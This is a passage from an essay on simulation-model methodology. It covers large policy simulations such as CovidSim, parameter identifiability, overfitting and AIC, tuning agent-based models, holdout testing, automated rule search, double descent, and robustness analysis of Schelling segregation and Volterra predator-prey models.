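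A model with short rules can still be hard to analyze. Children could play Schelling's segregation model with coins, but the first rigorous analysis appeared 43 years after he described it in 1969. Brandt and colleagues write that it is "surprisingly difficult" even to define the segregation that people see in simulations. Some tiny models will never be fully understood. The rules of Conway's Game of Life fit into two sentences, but people have built working computers out of its patterns. Alan Turing's work on computation implies that no general method can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out.

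### Large simulations for policy

In public policy, where mistakes do the most harm, modellers often build very large simulations. In *Seven Problems with Massive Simulation Models for Policy Decision-Making*, the philosopher Grüne-Yanoff compares two simulations of a smallpox attack. Both test whether health services could contain an outbreak by tracing infected people's contacts and vaccinating only those contacts. The larger one also tests vaccinating everyone.

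The larger model, published by Eubank and colleagues in 2004, represents 1.5 million inhabitants of Portland, Oregon, who move between about 181,000 locations on daily schedules derived from census data. The smaller model, published by Burke and colleagues in 2006, represents 6,000 or 50,000 people in invented towns. Each town has households, one school and one workplace, and the towns share a hospital. Both teams concluded that tracing could contain an outbreak. With a four-day delay, the Portland model produced 0.54 deaths per initially infected person with tracing and 0.39 with mass vaccination.

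Portland's census data don't show how close people get to each other inside a building, although that matters a great deal for smallpox. The modellers filled the gap with assumptions that they called "nothing more than reasonable guesses". They also had to choose how many people the health services could trace in a day, and described their numbers as probably unrealistic. Grüne-Yanoff doesn't blame them for improvising. His point is that each added detail needs a value, and if the modeller has to guess it, the detail may make the model less accurate. (More adjustable values also bring a danger of fitting the data too closely.)

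Grüne-Yanoff also thinks that the Portland modellers could not have worked out how much each of their many mechanisms contributed to the result. They did test one important assumption, whether infectious people stay at home. All the vaccination policies gave similar results if people stayed at home, but if they didn't, vaccinating a random part of the population was much worse than either tracing or mass vaccination. This is useful to know, but Grüne-Yanoff notes that a small model could have produced the same kind of comparison with fewer resources.

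I think the most important part of the paper for policymakers is his warning that people who recognize their own city in a simulation may trust it more, even though they are less able to check it.

The comparison doesn't show that the smaller model gave better advice. There has been no modern smallpox epidemic to test either model against, and Burke and colleagues also guessed, for instance when they gave people ten contacts at home and seven at work. Grüne-Yanoff accepts that some massive models justify policies better than some small ones, and objects only to a general preference for massive models.

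CovidSim has 940 parameters, too many for the team that tested it to vary them all. With help from CovidSim's developers, they picked 60 candidates, narrowed these to 19, and ran the program 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. The relative uncertainty in the predicted deaths was about three times that of the inputs in one scenario and twice in the other. In the scenario with stricter measures, the average prediction was almost double the original report's figure of 8,700 deaths.

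Three parameters accounted for about half of the variation in one scenario and two thirds in the other: how long people are infected before they become infectious, how well social distancing works, and how soon the isolation of cases begins. It is encouraging that a model with hundreds of parameters may depend mainly on a few, but outsiders needed the developers' help to find them. In both scenarios, the predictions also failed to capture the actual number of deaths, partly because the simulated epidemic started too late. Varying the 19 parameters could not correct a wrong starting date or add a cause missing from the model.

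### Recovering parameters from data

When modellers can't measure a parameter directly, they often infer it by finding the value that makes the model's output match the data. This works only if different values lead to different output.

Suppose each household on the street with Christmas lights looks out of the window with probability *p* on any evening. If it looks and sees enough lit houses, it puts up its own lights with probability *q*. When enough houses are lit, its chance of putting up lights that evening is *pq*, and the two parameters affect the output only through this product. If the data show that *pq* is 0.12, then *p* might be 0.3 and *q* 0.4, or *p* might be 0.6 and *q* 0.2, and we couldn't tell which from any number of photographs of the street.

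The two versions of the model match last year's lights equally well, but they predict different effects when somebody intervenes. If a leaflet persuades everyone to look out every evening, the chance rises to 0.4 in the first version but only to 0.2 in the second.

In *No Free Lunch when Estimating Simulation Parameters*, Carrella (2021) ran 41 simulation models with known parameter values, treated the output as if it were real data, and checked whether nine estimation methods could recover the values. About half of the agent-based models had at least one parameter that could not be recovered, even though he estimated only two to eight parameters in each. Having few parameters therefore makes this check easier to run, but doesn't guarantee that all of them can be recovered.

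No method was best for all models, or even for all the parameters of one model, and each failed on at least one parameter that another could recover. Choosing the right method improved the estimates more than running the model four times as often. Carrella therefore recommends that modellers repeat the test for every new model, and prefers methods that take little computation to test. Testing five methods that search for the best fit on 500 artificial data sets, with 1,000 runs per search, takes 2.5 million runs, while methods that learn from a fixed table of runs can all share the same 1,000.

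A failed test can show a modeller that she needs data she hadn't thought to collect. On the street, for example, she could ask people how often they look out of the window, which would give her *p* and therefore *q*.

### Modules, documentation and stand-ins

Defenders of large models can reply that engineers build and check very complicated things all the time, for example by dividing a program into modules and testing each one separately. This would have caught the mistake in the followers' code. A programmer who puts a single follower on a flat grid and watches it for three steps will see it walk back and forth, and can run the same test on a module of an enormous program.

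But modules that work separately can still be hard to understand together. Grüne-Yanoff cites an argument by the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg about climate models, whose modules exchange intermediate results throughout a run. The atmosphere module affects the ocean module, which affects the atmosphere in turn, so the final temperature isn't a sum of separate contributions. Lenhard and Winsberg call this "fuzzy modularity". Testing modules one by one is a good way to find programming errors, but it doesn't show which mechanism produced a result.

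Standard documentation makes models easier to replicate. In 2006, the ecologist Volker Grimm and his colleagues proposed a fixed format for describing agent-based models, called ODD (overview, design concepts, details). It requires modellers to state, among other things, the model's purpose, the order of events and the starting state. This would have helped Schelling's readers, since his rule for moving had gaps. However, a description can be correct when the program is wrong. Weisberg and Muldoon's written rule for followers contained the right comparison, so to find the error in the program, someone still had to check the rule against the code or write a new program from it.

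A third reply is to replace a slow simulation with a fast statistical approximation. The modeller runs the simulation a few thousand times, fits a formula that predicts the output from the parameters, and then uses the formula to explore other parameter values. The Cornell modellers fitted a linear formula to their 2,000 settings to estimate how strongly each parameter affected infections.

This works well if the output changes smoothly. It would work badly for Schelling's ring, where almost nothing happens below a threshold of 0.353, enormous blocks appear just above it, and the blocks get shorter as the threshold approaches one half. A straight line through those results would be wrong nearly everywhere. A modeller should test her formula against new runs of the full simulation, but with dozens of parameters, she is unlikely to place a run where the jump is unless she already suspects it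 is there.

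## Overfitting: when a simulation is tuned too closely to the data

A modeller who infers enough parameters from the data can match almost any data, including the errors in them. Overfitting occurs when she fits the model so closely to those errors that it predicts new data worse.

Suppose the number of rats in a harbour rises by ten a year, from 100 in the first year to 140 in the fifth. Inspectors miscount by a few rats each year and report 103, 106, 122, 127 and 144. The best straight line through these counts misses each of them by two to four rats. A quartic, which is a curve with five adjustable coefficients, passes through all five exactly. In the sixth year there will be 150 rats. The line predicts 151, and the quartic predicts 243.

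To get the quartic's forecast, we multiply the five counts by 1, −5, 10, −10 and 5, in that order, and add the results. A mistake of three rats in the fourth year therefore moves the forecast by 30. The straight line's multipliers are −0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so a mistake in any one count moves its forecast by less than the mistake itself.

### Bias, variance and noise

Statisticians divide a model's expected squared error on new data into three parts:

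expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the systematic part of the error, which would remain if we could repeat the fitting on many data sets and average the predictions. Variance is how much the prediction varies from one data set to the next. Noise is the error in the new measurement, which no model can predict.

If the inspectors' errors have a standard deviation of four rats, we can calculate all three parts for a forecast of the sixth count. The table includes a third model, in which the number of rats never changes and the forecast is the average of the five counts.

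| Model | Fitted coefficients | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant number | 1 | 900 | 3 | 16 | 919 |
| Straight line | 2 | 0 | 18 | 16 | 34 |
| Quartic | 5 | 0 | 4,016 | 16 | 4,032 |

Taking square roots gives a typical miss of about 30 rats for the constant, 6 for the line and 63 for the quartic. The constant is the simplest model and has the least variance, but its forecast is about 30 rats too low however carefully the inspectors count. The quartic does worst even though it has no bias, since a straight line is a special case of a quartic.

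We could fill in this table only because we made up the harbour and knew the true trend. A modeller with real counts has to use the same data both to fit each model and to estimate how well it will predict.

### Akaike's criterion

In the early 1970s, the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to do this. His criterion is

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*,

where *k* is the number of fitted parameters and *L* is the likelihood, meaning the probability of the observed data under the model when its parameters have their best values. Lower scores are better. The term 2*k* corrects for an unfair advantage. On average, fitting *k* parameters makes the log-likelihood of the data in hand about *k* higher than the log-likelihood of an equal amount of new data.

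If one model has 3 parameters and a log-likelihood of −100, and another has 10 parameters and a log-likelihood of −97, the data are about 20 times as probable under the second. But the first scores 6 + 200 = 206 and the second 20 + 194 = 214, and the lower score is better, so the simpler model ranks first. The seven extra parameters add 14 points, and the better fit subtracts only six. The scores are relative, so AIC still ranks one model above the other when both are hopeless, with no indication that they are.

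The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued in 1994 that Akaike's result explains why scientists should care about simplicity. On their account, a model with too many adjustable parameters will probably predict worse, and AIC specifies how much better a model must fit to justify each extra parameter. Their argument doesn't depend on the claim that nature is simple, which people had often used to defend the preference for simple theories but which is hard to establish.

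Their argument also limits the preference for simpler models. With ten times as much data and the same quality of fit, the two log-likelihoods would be about −1,000 and −970. The scores would then be 2,006 and 1,960, so the ten-parameter model would score better. Someone who relies on this argument should therefore worry less about complexity as data accumulate.

Modellers can rarely apply AIC directly to an agent-based simulation, because they can't calculate *L*. *Large Population Models* (2025) describes the likelihood of agent-based models as typically intractable. In the Christmas lights example, if households need two lit neighbours, every run ends with either all 100 houses lit or only the original five. If 97 houses light up on a real street, the likelihood is zero and has no logarithm. The modeller can make the households' behaviour partly random, but there are about 10³⁰ possible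 patterns of lit and dark houses. If her model gives the real pattern a probability of one in a trillion, she needs about a trillion runs to see it once.

In practice, the modeler measures how far the model is from the data on a summary, such as the number of lit houses. But Akaike's theorem doesn't determine how much that distance must shrink to justify adding a parameter.

### Tuning a school of herring

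In *The perils of tweaking* (2012), Brian Epstein and Patrick Forber ask when a modeller may use data about a whole system to set the parameters of its members. They begin with a deliberately bad example, a simulated school of ten million herring. Each fish turns and swims away when it notices a predator or sees its neighbours react to one. When a killer whale approaches, the reaction spreads and the whole school reverses direction.

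Sonar measurements, however, show that a real school splits in two, leaves a wide gap for the whale, and joins up again behind it. So the modeller makes the five million simulated fish on the left "lefties", which turn left when threatened, and the five million on the right "righties". The simulated school now splits like the real one, but only because she programmed the fish to split.

Some scientists would ban all such adjustments. The atmospheric scientists David Randall and Bruce Wielicki argued in 1997 that modellers should measure parameters and set them before the first run. They called tuning "bad empiricism" and calibration "bad empiricism with a bag over its head". One team that simulated blood vessels emphasised that it took all 48 free parameters from the literature or from independent experiments, and changed none after seeing the results.

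Epstein and Forber think this ban goes too far, because tuning is a rough version of maximum likelihood estimation, a respected statistical method. If a coin lands heads 63 times in 100 tosses, the maximum likelihood estimate of its chance of heads is 0.63, the value that makes those tosses most probable. Nobody objects to using the tosses to choose that value. Someone who tunes a simulation also looks for the values that best fit the data, but has to search step by step because no formula gives the answer.

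The ban would also have ruled out good physics. Nobody in the nineteenth century could measure a molecule directly, so physicists worked out the two constants in van der Waals's equation from the pressure, volume and temperature of whole gases. Later methods, such as X-ray crystallography, refined the values.

Epstein and Forber accept that the comparison with coins is limited. A statistician knows what kind of process coin tossing is, so she only has to find a single number, but nobody has a comparable theory of herring. A simulation may also have dozens of parameters, and each one adds to the risk of overfitting. Epstein and Forber therefore suggest a procedure modelled on AIC. The modeller starts with every parameter fixed, frees them one at a time, and stops when the better fit no longer justifies another free parameter. They also recommend using whatever the modeller knows independently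 about the individuals, since observations of single herring, for example, would have given her no reason to believe in lefties.

### Testing on data the model has not seen

A less drastic rule than a ban is to tune the model on one part of the data and test it on the rest. If the harbour's modeller had set aside the fifth count, she could have fitted a line and a more flexible cubic to the first four. The line predicts about 137 rats for the fifth year, and the cubic, which passes through all four earlier counts, predicts 97. The inspectors counted 144, so she would have learned that the cubic was unreliable without waiting for the sixth year.

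*Empirically Grounded Agent-Based Models of Innovation Diffusion* (2016), a review of models of how new products and practices spread, recommends testing a model this way, by calibrating it on an earlier period and evaluating it on a later one. It also recommends cross-validation, in which the modeller splits the data into several parts and leaves out each in turn.

*Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026) fits its model on data from one period and checks it on data from a later one. In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of something to randomly chosen groups of customers and compares the results. When AI agents took the customers' place, the simulated effects were much too large. The researchers therefore ran the simulation on the period before each test, when both groups saw the old version, and fitted a correction to the known outcomes. When they applied the correction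 to the tests themselves, it cut the squared error about 77-fold over 16 experiments, which means the errors were about nine times smaller. A forecast of no effect would be a useful comparison, since it also does well when real effects are small.

Epstein and Forber object that holding data back wastes it. They borrow an example from Christopher Hitchcock and Sober about two scientists fitting curves. Penny fits hers to part of the data and successfully predicts the rest, while Annie fits hers to all of it. If both have guarded against overfitting in some other way, Annie's curve should predict better because she used more data, even though Penny's method seems more impressive. In the harbour, a straight-line forecast for year six has a variance of about 18 if we use all five counts, but 133 if we use only the first three.

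They also reject a stricter version of the rule, which allows modellers to use the tuning data to adjust parameters but not to change mechanisms. Peter Bearman and colleagues mapped the romantic relationships in an American high school and found almost no short loops, such as the ring of four that forms when two couples swap partners. They inferred from the network's shape that the students followed a taboo, and used an agent-based model to support the idea. The overall pattern was evidence about the rules individuals followed, and it would have been odd to ignore it.

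The second objection is convincing, but the first has less force for simulations. Annie needs some other protection against overfitting, and in curve fitting she has AIC. A simulator usually can't use AIC because it requires a likelihood, but she can hold back data without calculating one. Once the model has passed the test, she can refit it to all the data, so her final forecast still uses everything she has.

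A harder problem arises when the model fails its test. Naomi Oreskes and colleagues complained in 1994 that modellers then tune the model again, this time to the data that were meant to test it. Epstein and Forber reply that this is still progress towards an accurate model, provided that the modeller guards against overfitting. They may be right, but the modeller no longer has any unused data to show that the model is accurate.

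A modeler doesn't necessarily have to wait for future data to test a simulation's predictions. According to *State of the field*, an article on why novel prediction matters, philosophers who think that prediction supports a theory better than accommodation now mostly ask whether scientists used the evidence in building the theory. By that standard, a simulation can predict the rat counts of 1950, as long as nobody consulted them while tuning it.

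### The collective pattern inside the individuals

Tuning carries a second risk, which Epstein and Forber think most people have overlooked. Modellers simulate individuals to see how a collective pattern arises, but if they tune the individuals to that pattern, they may build the pattern in from the start. The lefties and righties each reproduce part of the school's behaviour rather than really modelling a herring. If they swapped places before the whale arrived, the school would no longer split.

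Someone who only wants a forecast may do better with an equation for the whole system than with a model of individuals. But the economist Robert Lucas argued that equations fitted to a whole economy tend to fail when policy changes, because people change their expectations and then their choices. A model built on what individuals want and can do has a better chance of still working after the change.

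Economists often simplify such models by replacing a population with one "representative agent", whose choices match the total. The economist Kevin Hoover calls this agent "an aggregate in microeconomic drag", comparable to the average man with 2.3 children. Epstein and Forber argue that making all the agents identical reduces overfitting, because it leaves fewer parameters to tune, but makes smuggling more likely.

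A second invented street, where nobody copies anyone, shows both dangers. Fifty of its 100 households are eager, and each eager household that hasn't yet put up lights has a one in five chance of doing so on any evening. The other fifty never put up lights. On the first evening ten households put up lights, which is the expected number. One modeller assumes that all the households are alike and estimates that each has a one in ten chance. Another gives every household its own chance and finds that the best fit is 1 for the ten households with lights and 0 for the other ninety.

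| | Lit after one evening | Expected after ten evenings |
|---|---|---|
| The street | 10 | 45 |
| Identical households | 10 | 65 |
| A separate chance for each household | 10 | 10 |

The second modeller has overfitted. The first uses only one parameter, but it describes the street as a whole, and she has attributed it to individual households. None of them has a one in ten chance of putting up lights on a given evening.

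A modeller who allowed for two kinds of household could do better with one more evening of data. If eight more houses light up on the second evening, a fifth fewer than on the first, she can work out that eager households have a one in five chance and that there are fifty of them. But she would need a reason to assume two kinds, and would probably have to get it by talking to the residents.

The single threshold that Silva-Inclán fitted to Chicago may be a real case of this, if it absorbed the effects of banks and landlords. Epstein and Forber's own example is TRANSIMS, a simulation of city traffic in which cars jump between cells along a street. A modeller who wanted to represent road conditions could add many parameters for the details, but she would risk overfitting. She could instead add a single number for road conditions in general and tune it until the traffic looked right, but then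 she might not know what the number represented.

They suggest testing whether each part of a simulation still represents what it is supposed to, separately from whether the output is accurate. One way is to move a part into a different simulation and see whether it still works. A model of a driver that works only in the city it was tuned for probably represents that city's traffic rather than a driver. But they don't think a model has to pass this test. In the high school, the shape of the network was good evidence for the taboo even without a separate study of individual students.

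### Letting a program search for the rules

The herring modeller changed her rule by hand, but a program can try thousands of changes. Joshua Epstein (2023), in *Inverse Generative Social Science*, proposes making this kind of automated search a standard method. (This is a different Epstein from the one in the herring example.) The modeller specifies a target pattern, a list of ingredients for rules and the permitted ways of combining them. The program generates random rules, runs the agent-based model with each and scores how close the result comes to the target. It keeps the better rules, alters some at random, swaps parts between others, and repeats this for many generations.

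In one application, Gunaratne and colleagues looked for rules that produce stable mixed neighbourhoods in a version of Schelling's model. The highest possible score was one third. Schelling's own preference for similar neighbours scored 0.06, as expected from a rule known for producing segregation. The best rule scored 0.30 and was surprisingly short. Apart from a minus sign, it divides a household's habit of moving by the share of similar neighbours.

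With six ingredients and the four operations of arithmetic, such a search can choose from about 28 million expressions that use five ingredients each, although many are equivalent. The winning rule contains no adjustable number, so counting its parameters would wrongly suggest that the search had no freedom.

Chesney, Jaffer and Pasley (2024), in *Examining inverse generative social science to study targets of interest*, point out that infinitely many rules can produce any given pattern perfectly. For example, a die loaded to favor six could be rolled on a slope that makes every face come up equally often, but it would still be loaded. They also compare the search for rules to data dredging. If a researcher tests 20 worthless ideas at the usual 5 percent level, she should expect one to look real, and the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. They conclude that inverse generative social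 science is a good way to find hypotheses, but that researchers should treat its results as exploratory.

Joshua Epstein holds that a rule must be able to generate a pattern to explain it, but that generating it isn't enough. His safeguards against overfitting include limiting the length of rules or subtracting points from a rule's score for each element, which also makes the rules easier to understand. In a study of alcohol consumption in New York State, the best-fitting rule had square roots nested three deep, and the simplest one, which depended only on how much people enjoyed drinking, fitted worst. He also requires the agents to be cognitively plausible, with emotions, limited reasoning and sensitivity to other people. When several plausible rules fit, he recommends collecting new data about individuals to decide between them.

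The last safeguard is the best, because it tests the rule itself. Limits on length reduce overfitting but can't show which of two short rules people follow. Checking plausibility is weaker still, since people can usually think of a story for a rule after seeing that it works. Chesney and colleagues describe a way to check plausibility earlier. In a later study of drinking, the researchers gave the program only ingredients from an established psychological theory. This excluded many absurd rules in advance, but also any good ones the theory had missed.

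Programs can tune ordinary parameters too. In *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* (2026), a language model receives the simulation's errors after each run, writes a few sentences about them and proposes new values within fixed bounds. A program can keep tuning long after a person would tire and stop, so the modeller needs to decide beforehand which data to withhold from it.

### When few parameters mislead

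AIC penalizes a model for each fitted parameter, which makes sense for a polynomial but not for a model like the sine wave with an adjustable frequency. Dubova and colleagues mention another one-parameter model, which can trace anything from a straight line to the outline of an elephant.

A similar trick lets a model with one parameter fit the street perfectly. We write 1 for each lit house and 0 for each dark one, then put the hundred digits after a decimal point to make a single number. The model's only rule is that a house is lit if its digit in this number is 1, so it reproduces the photograph exactly. Akaike's theorem doesn't cover this model, because it assumes that the likelihood changes smoothly with the parameters, but someone who only counted parameters would not notice the problem. If we applied the formula anyway, the model's AIC would be 2, since *k* is 1 and the likelihood is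 1, compared with about 139 for a model that has no parameters and tosses a fair coin for each house.

Simplifications can also make a model's predictions worse, as with the constant number of rats. Dubova and colleagues collect several real examples. Some simple models of brain activity falsely detect rhythms when activity is only drifting slowly. In a study of LEGO sets, the estimated relation between price and the minimum age on the box was positive, negative or absent, depending on whether the researchers included the number and weight of the pieces.

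Wrong simplifications can also misdirect later research. Dubova and colleagues describe a simulated community of scientists who started with an inaccurate model of their world and improved it through experiments. The simulated scientists developed better models when they chose experiments at random than when they used their current model to choose them.

Complicated models have been little better than models with a few important variables at predicting whether offenders will commit new crimes or how the lives of children in fragile families will turn out. Whether a simplification helps depends largely on whether it is true enough, which a modeller can't judge from the number of variables left in the model.

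### Double descent

Research on machine learning has found a more surprising exception called double descent, in which prediction error falls, rises and then falls again as parameters are added. Dubova and colleagues illustrate it with noisy data generated from a cubic curve. A straight line is too simple to fit the data. A polynomial of degree 3 predicts well, and one of degree 20 swings wildly between the points, as the rat example would lead us to expect. But a polynomial of degree 1,000 predicts well again.

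For one simple case, we can calculate the variance exactly. Suppose there are 20 data points, the inputs are drawn independently from a normal distribution, and the model predicts the outcome by multiplying each input by a coefficient and adding the results. When many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly, the fitting procedure picks the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

| Coefficients | Variance, as a multiple of the noise |
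|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 1.1 |
| 18 | 18 |
| 20 | Infinite |
| 22 | 20 |
| 40 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 0.11 |

With 20 coefficients and 20 points, exactly one solution fits perfectly, and it has to follow every error in the data, even if that requires large coefficients. The quartic through five rat counts also had as many coefficients as points. With 200 coefficients, infinitely many solutions fit perfectly, and the procedure can choose one with small coefficients, which noise barely affects. This introduces some bias, because it shrinks the real effects too.

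The large model is therefore more restricted than it looks. Regularization is any method of reducing variance by penalizing complexity, and here the fitting procedure imposes the penalty even though nobody deliberately added one. Dubova and colleagues call this implicit regularization. They suggest judging the simplicity of the whole modelling process, including how the model is fitted.

Later work has made double descent less mysterious and suggests that it matters in fewer settings. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it to about three decades before it became widely known, and shows that it also occurs in linear models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that the hump in the error generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size, perhaps because common training methods, such as stopping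 early, already suppress it.

The effect varies between fields. *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (Vigl, 2025) reports cases with scarce data in which very large networks beat smaller ones, but concludes that researchers have to check for the effect in each field. For simulations, the closest evidence comes from *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling* (Klishin, Kutz and Manohar, 2026). Reduced-order models approximate a large system with a small number of patterns and take little computation to run. The paper uses 100 patterns to reconstruct sea surface temperature at 44,219 locations from a few sensors.

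With noisy readings and no regularization, the error rose sharply when the number of sensors came close to 100, the number of patterns, so adding sensors could make the reconstruction worse. Using knowledge of how strongly each pattern usually varies eliminated the spike.

The polynomial case differs from an agent-based model. The second descent depends on a fitting procedure that favours small coefficients, which make a polynomial's curve smoother. The parameters of an agent-based model usually represent something specific, so shrinking them doesn't make the model simpler. Changing an infectious period from six days to nearly zero makes the model describe a different disease. Tuning by hand or using a program to search for the best fit also doesn't inherently favour settings that predict well. So a modeller has no reason to expect that adding parameters to an overfitted simulation will fix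 the overfitting.

She can borrow explicit regularization, though, by penalizing values that are far from what other people have measured. Suppose doctors have found that people become infectious five days after catching a disease, give or take a day. Her model fits the epidemic curve best at nine days, where its misfit score is six points lower than at five. If she adds a penalty equal to the squared distance from five days, moving to nine would add 16 points of penalty and reduce the misfit by only six. If the misfit score is also quadratic, the total is lowest at about 6.1 days. She should still ask why nine days fit the curve best. Perhaps cases take several days to reach the official statistics, and her model is missing that reporting delay.

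## Telling a finding from an accident of the assumptions

A modeller who never fits her model to data cannot overfit it in the statistical sense of matching noise, but she can keep changing its assumptions until it produces the result she hoped for. That result may be an artefact, meaning that it comes from an incidental choice rather than from the mechanism she set out to study. She can't guard against this by holding back data, because she has none.

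Simple models can contain artefacts too. Suppose the theory is that households on the invented street put up Christmas lights once half their neighbours have. The theory doesn't specify who counts as a neighbour, so the modeller has to decide how far along the street each household looks. The table shows what happens on a loop of 100 houses when five randomly chosen houses start out lit.

| Neighbours each household looks at | Lit neighbours it needs | Runs in which the whole street lights up |
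|---|---|---|
| Nearest two | 1 | All |
| Nearest four | 2 | About 60 percent |
| Nearest six | 3 | About 8 percent |

If each house has two neighbours, one lit house is enough to start the spread, but if each has six, it takes three lit houses close together. Someone could therefore publish the two-neighbour version to show that copying is a powerful force, or the six-neighbour version to show that it is weak. Both programs would be free of errors and would fit the theory.

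A larger model gives its author more choices of this kind. Each extra yes-or-no assumption doubles the number of possible versions, so ten of them allow 1,024. If one version in a hundred shows some striking result by accident, about ten of the 1,024 do, and a modeller who tries 50 versions at random has roughly a 40 percent chance of finding at least one. Readers see only the version she publishes. She can publish an accidental result without being dishonest, because she may stop looking for mistakes once the output seems right.

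### Robustness analysis

Levins proposed in 1966 that biologists should study the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. If the models agree, the result probably doesn't depend on the details of any one simplification. As he put it, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." Weisberg turned this idea into a four-step procedure in *Robustness Analysis* (2006). His main example is the Volterra principle, according to which anything that kills both predators and prey favours the prey.

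The first step is to collect several models and look for a result they share. Volterra's original equations contain an obviously false assumption, that prey would multiply without limit if nothing ate them. So let crowding slow their growth until it stops at *K* animals, and let fishing remove both kinds at a rate of *δ* per head. In the notation used earlier, the two populations then balance at

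*V* = (*m* + *δ*)/(*ab*) and *P* = [*r*(1 − *V*/*K*) − *δ*]/*a*.

More fishing means a larger *δ*, which raises the number of prey, *V*. It lowers the number of predators, *P*, both directly and because the prey are now more crowded. If crowding limits the prey in the invented sea to 600, there are 45 predators and 150 prey without fishing, and 30 predators and 200 prey with it. The ratio of predators to prey falls from 0.3 to 0.15, so the Volterra principle still holds when the model includes crowding.

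The endless cycles of the original model depend on the assumption that there is no crowding, which nobody believes. With any crowding at all, the swings die away.

The second step is to find the shared structure that produces the result in the models. Here, the predators live on the prey and kill them, which Weisberg calls negative coupling. The third step is to turn this into a conditional claim about the world: other things being equal, if two species are coupled in this way, a poison that harms both will increase the number of prey relative to predators.

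In the fourth step, the modeller looks for conditions under which the claim fails. In the harbour where households feed the cats, for example, the poison reduces the number of rats but not the number of cats.

In *The Robust Volterra Principle* (2008), Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman later distinguished three kinds of robustness. A result has parameter robustness if it still holds when the model's numerical values change, structural robustness if it holds when new mechanisms such as crowding are added, and representational robustness if it holds in a different kind of model. To test representational robustness, they replaced the equations with simulations of individual predators and prey, and the Volterra principle still held.

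### Agreement among false models

Orzack and Sober, who had criticized Levins's three-way trade-off, also asked why agreement among models should count as evidence. If we knew that one of the models was true, anything they all implied would have to be true. But biologists usually know that all their models are false, and false models can agree on a false result, for example because they share a mistaken assumption.

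Levins replied that the models in a robustness analysis share a common core, which biologists have reason to believe, and differ only in the assumptions they add to it. If we try every possible added assumption and the result follows each time, then it follows from the core alone. The support for the core itself comes from observations of nature, not from the agreement among models.

This is a good reply in principle, but modellers can rarely try every possibility. Both versions of the invented sea contain exactly two species. Suppose it also contains killer whales that eat the predators, and that fishing kills some of the whales too. The average number of predators is now the number the whales need to maintain their population. Fishing raises that number, so there are more predators and fewer of the prey they eat. We would not have discovered this by varying only the crowding and the capture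 rate.

In *Buyer Beware* (2011), Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova argue that modellers never manage to replace all their false assumptions, so a result shared by every version of a model may depend on the ones that remain. They see robustness analysis as a way to discover hypotheses about causes rather than to confirm them.

Weisberg can accept much of this, because in his account scientists still have to check whether a real system has the common structure. I think the critics are right about confirmation, but their argument doesn't count against using the method to find artefacts. If a result disappears when the modeller changes an arbitrary assumption, she has learned that it was an artefact, or at least that it holds less widely than she thought. She learns less if the result survives, and how much she learns depends on how different the models were.

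### Segregation among people who want to mix

Schelling's segregation model has probably gone through more of these tests than any other agent-based model. His households are content to live entirely among their own group, which might explain the segregation. Pancs and Vriend (2003) tested this explanation in *Schelling's Spatial Proximity Model of Segregation Revisited* by giving households a strict preference for an even mix.

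Pancs and Vriend used a board with five rows and five columns, with ten households from each of two groups and five empty squares. At each step, the program picked a household at random and moved it to the place it liked best. They also tried a ring of 20 households, each with four neighbours on either side, where a household moves by squeezing in between two others. They did 1,000 runs of 100,000 steps for each preference and counted the clusters at the end of each run, with two clusters meaning complete segregation.

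| What households want | Average clusters, board | Average clusters, ring |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random placement) | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| At least half their own group, as in Schelling | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| An even mix, but any majority rather than a minority | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| An even mix, with no bias towards their own group | 5.0 | 2.0 |

On the board, 91 percent of runs with Schelling's preferences ended in complete segregation. When households wanted an even mix but disliked being outnumbered, the figure rose to 98 percent. This bias matters because there are rarely enough evenly mixed places for everyone, and a household that can't find one will choose a place where nearly everyone is like itself over one where it is heavily outnumbered. When Pancs and Vriend removed the bias, the board stayed much more mixed. Their conclusions stayed the same when they made other changes, such as joining up the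 board's edges or letting everyone move at once.

On the ring, even unbiased households separated completely, for a different reason. A newcomer can always find an even mix by squeezing in at the border between the two groups, but this pushes another household away from the border, and that household then wants to move back. At any moment, only four of the 20 households have the even mix they all want. Pancs and Vriend proved that complete segregation is the only long-run outcome on a ring of any size, provided the two groups are equal in size and each is larger than the number of neighbours a household has on one side.

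So a modeller who checked only the ring would conclude that the bias is irrelevant, and one who checked only the board would conclude that it is essential. Pancs and Vriend call the two versions "qualitatively very different models". In their working paper, they wrote that a preference for integration "will lead to segregation", but in the published version (Pancs and Vriend, 2007) they wrote that it "may" do so. In *Residential segregation in an all-integrationist world*, Zhang (2004) also found that segregation emerges and persists when everyone prefers a half-and-half neighbourhood, again assuming that households would rather be in the majority than the minority.

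In *Segregation That No One Seeks*, Muldoon, Smith and Weisberg (2012) simulated people who want to be outnumbered. They scattered 498 agents of three equally common types over a 35-by-35 grid whose opposite edges join up. An agent is content if its own type makes up less than a third of everyone within a certain radius. Otherwise it walks up to ten squares in a random direction. They ran the model 100 times for each radius from 1 to 24.5.

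When agents could see less than five squares around them, they never settled down, and only tiny clusters appeared and dissolved. With a larger radius they nearly always settled, and in about three quarters of the settled cities the types had formed separate clusters. Typical clusters grew to about 33 agents at a radius of 16 and shrank again above 20. At 24.5 everyone could see the whole city, so nobody could be in a minority and nobody settled.

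Arithmetic helps explain this. At a radius of 8, an agent sees 197 squares, which hold about 80 agents on average. It can therefore tolerate roughly 26 of its own type, and all of them could live within three squares of it. Agents of the same type who live close together also see nearly the same squares, so when one is satisfied, the others usually are too.

The agents in Muldoon and colleagues' model get what they want because each is in a minority in the wider area and doesn't mind who lives next door. Real people who wanted to be in a minority would presumably also care who lives next door. When Muldoon and colleagues gave distant agents less weight, clusters still formed unless the weight fell too steeply with distance. Their result shows that a city can be mixed at one scale and segregated at another, but I don't think it shows that segregation is nearly inevitable whatever people prefer.

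### An error about thresholds

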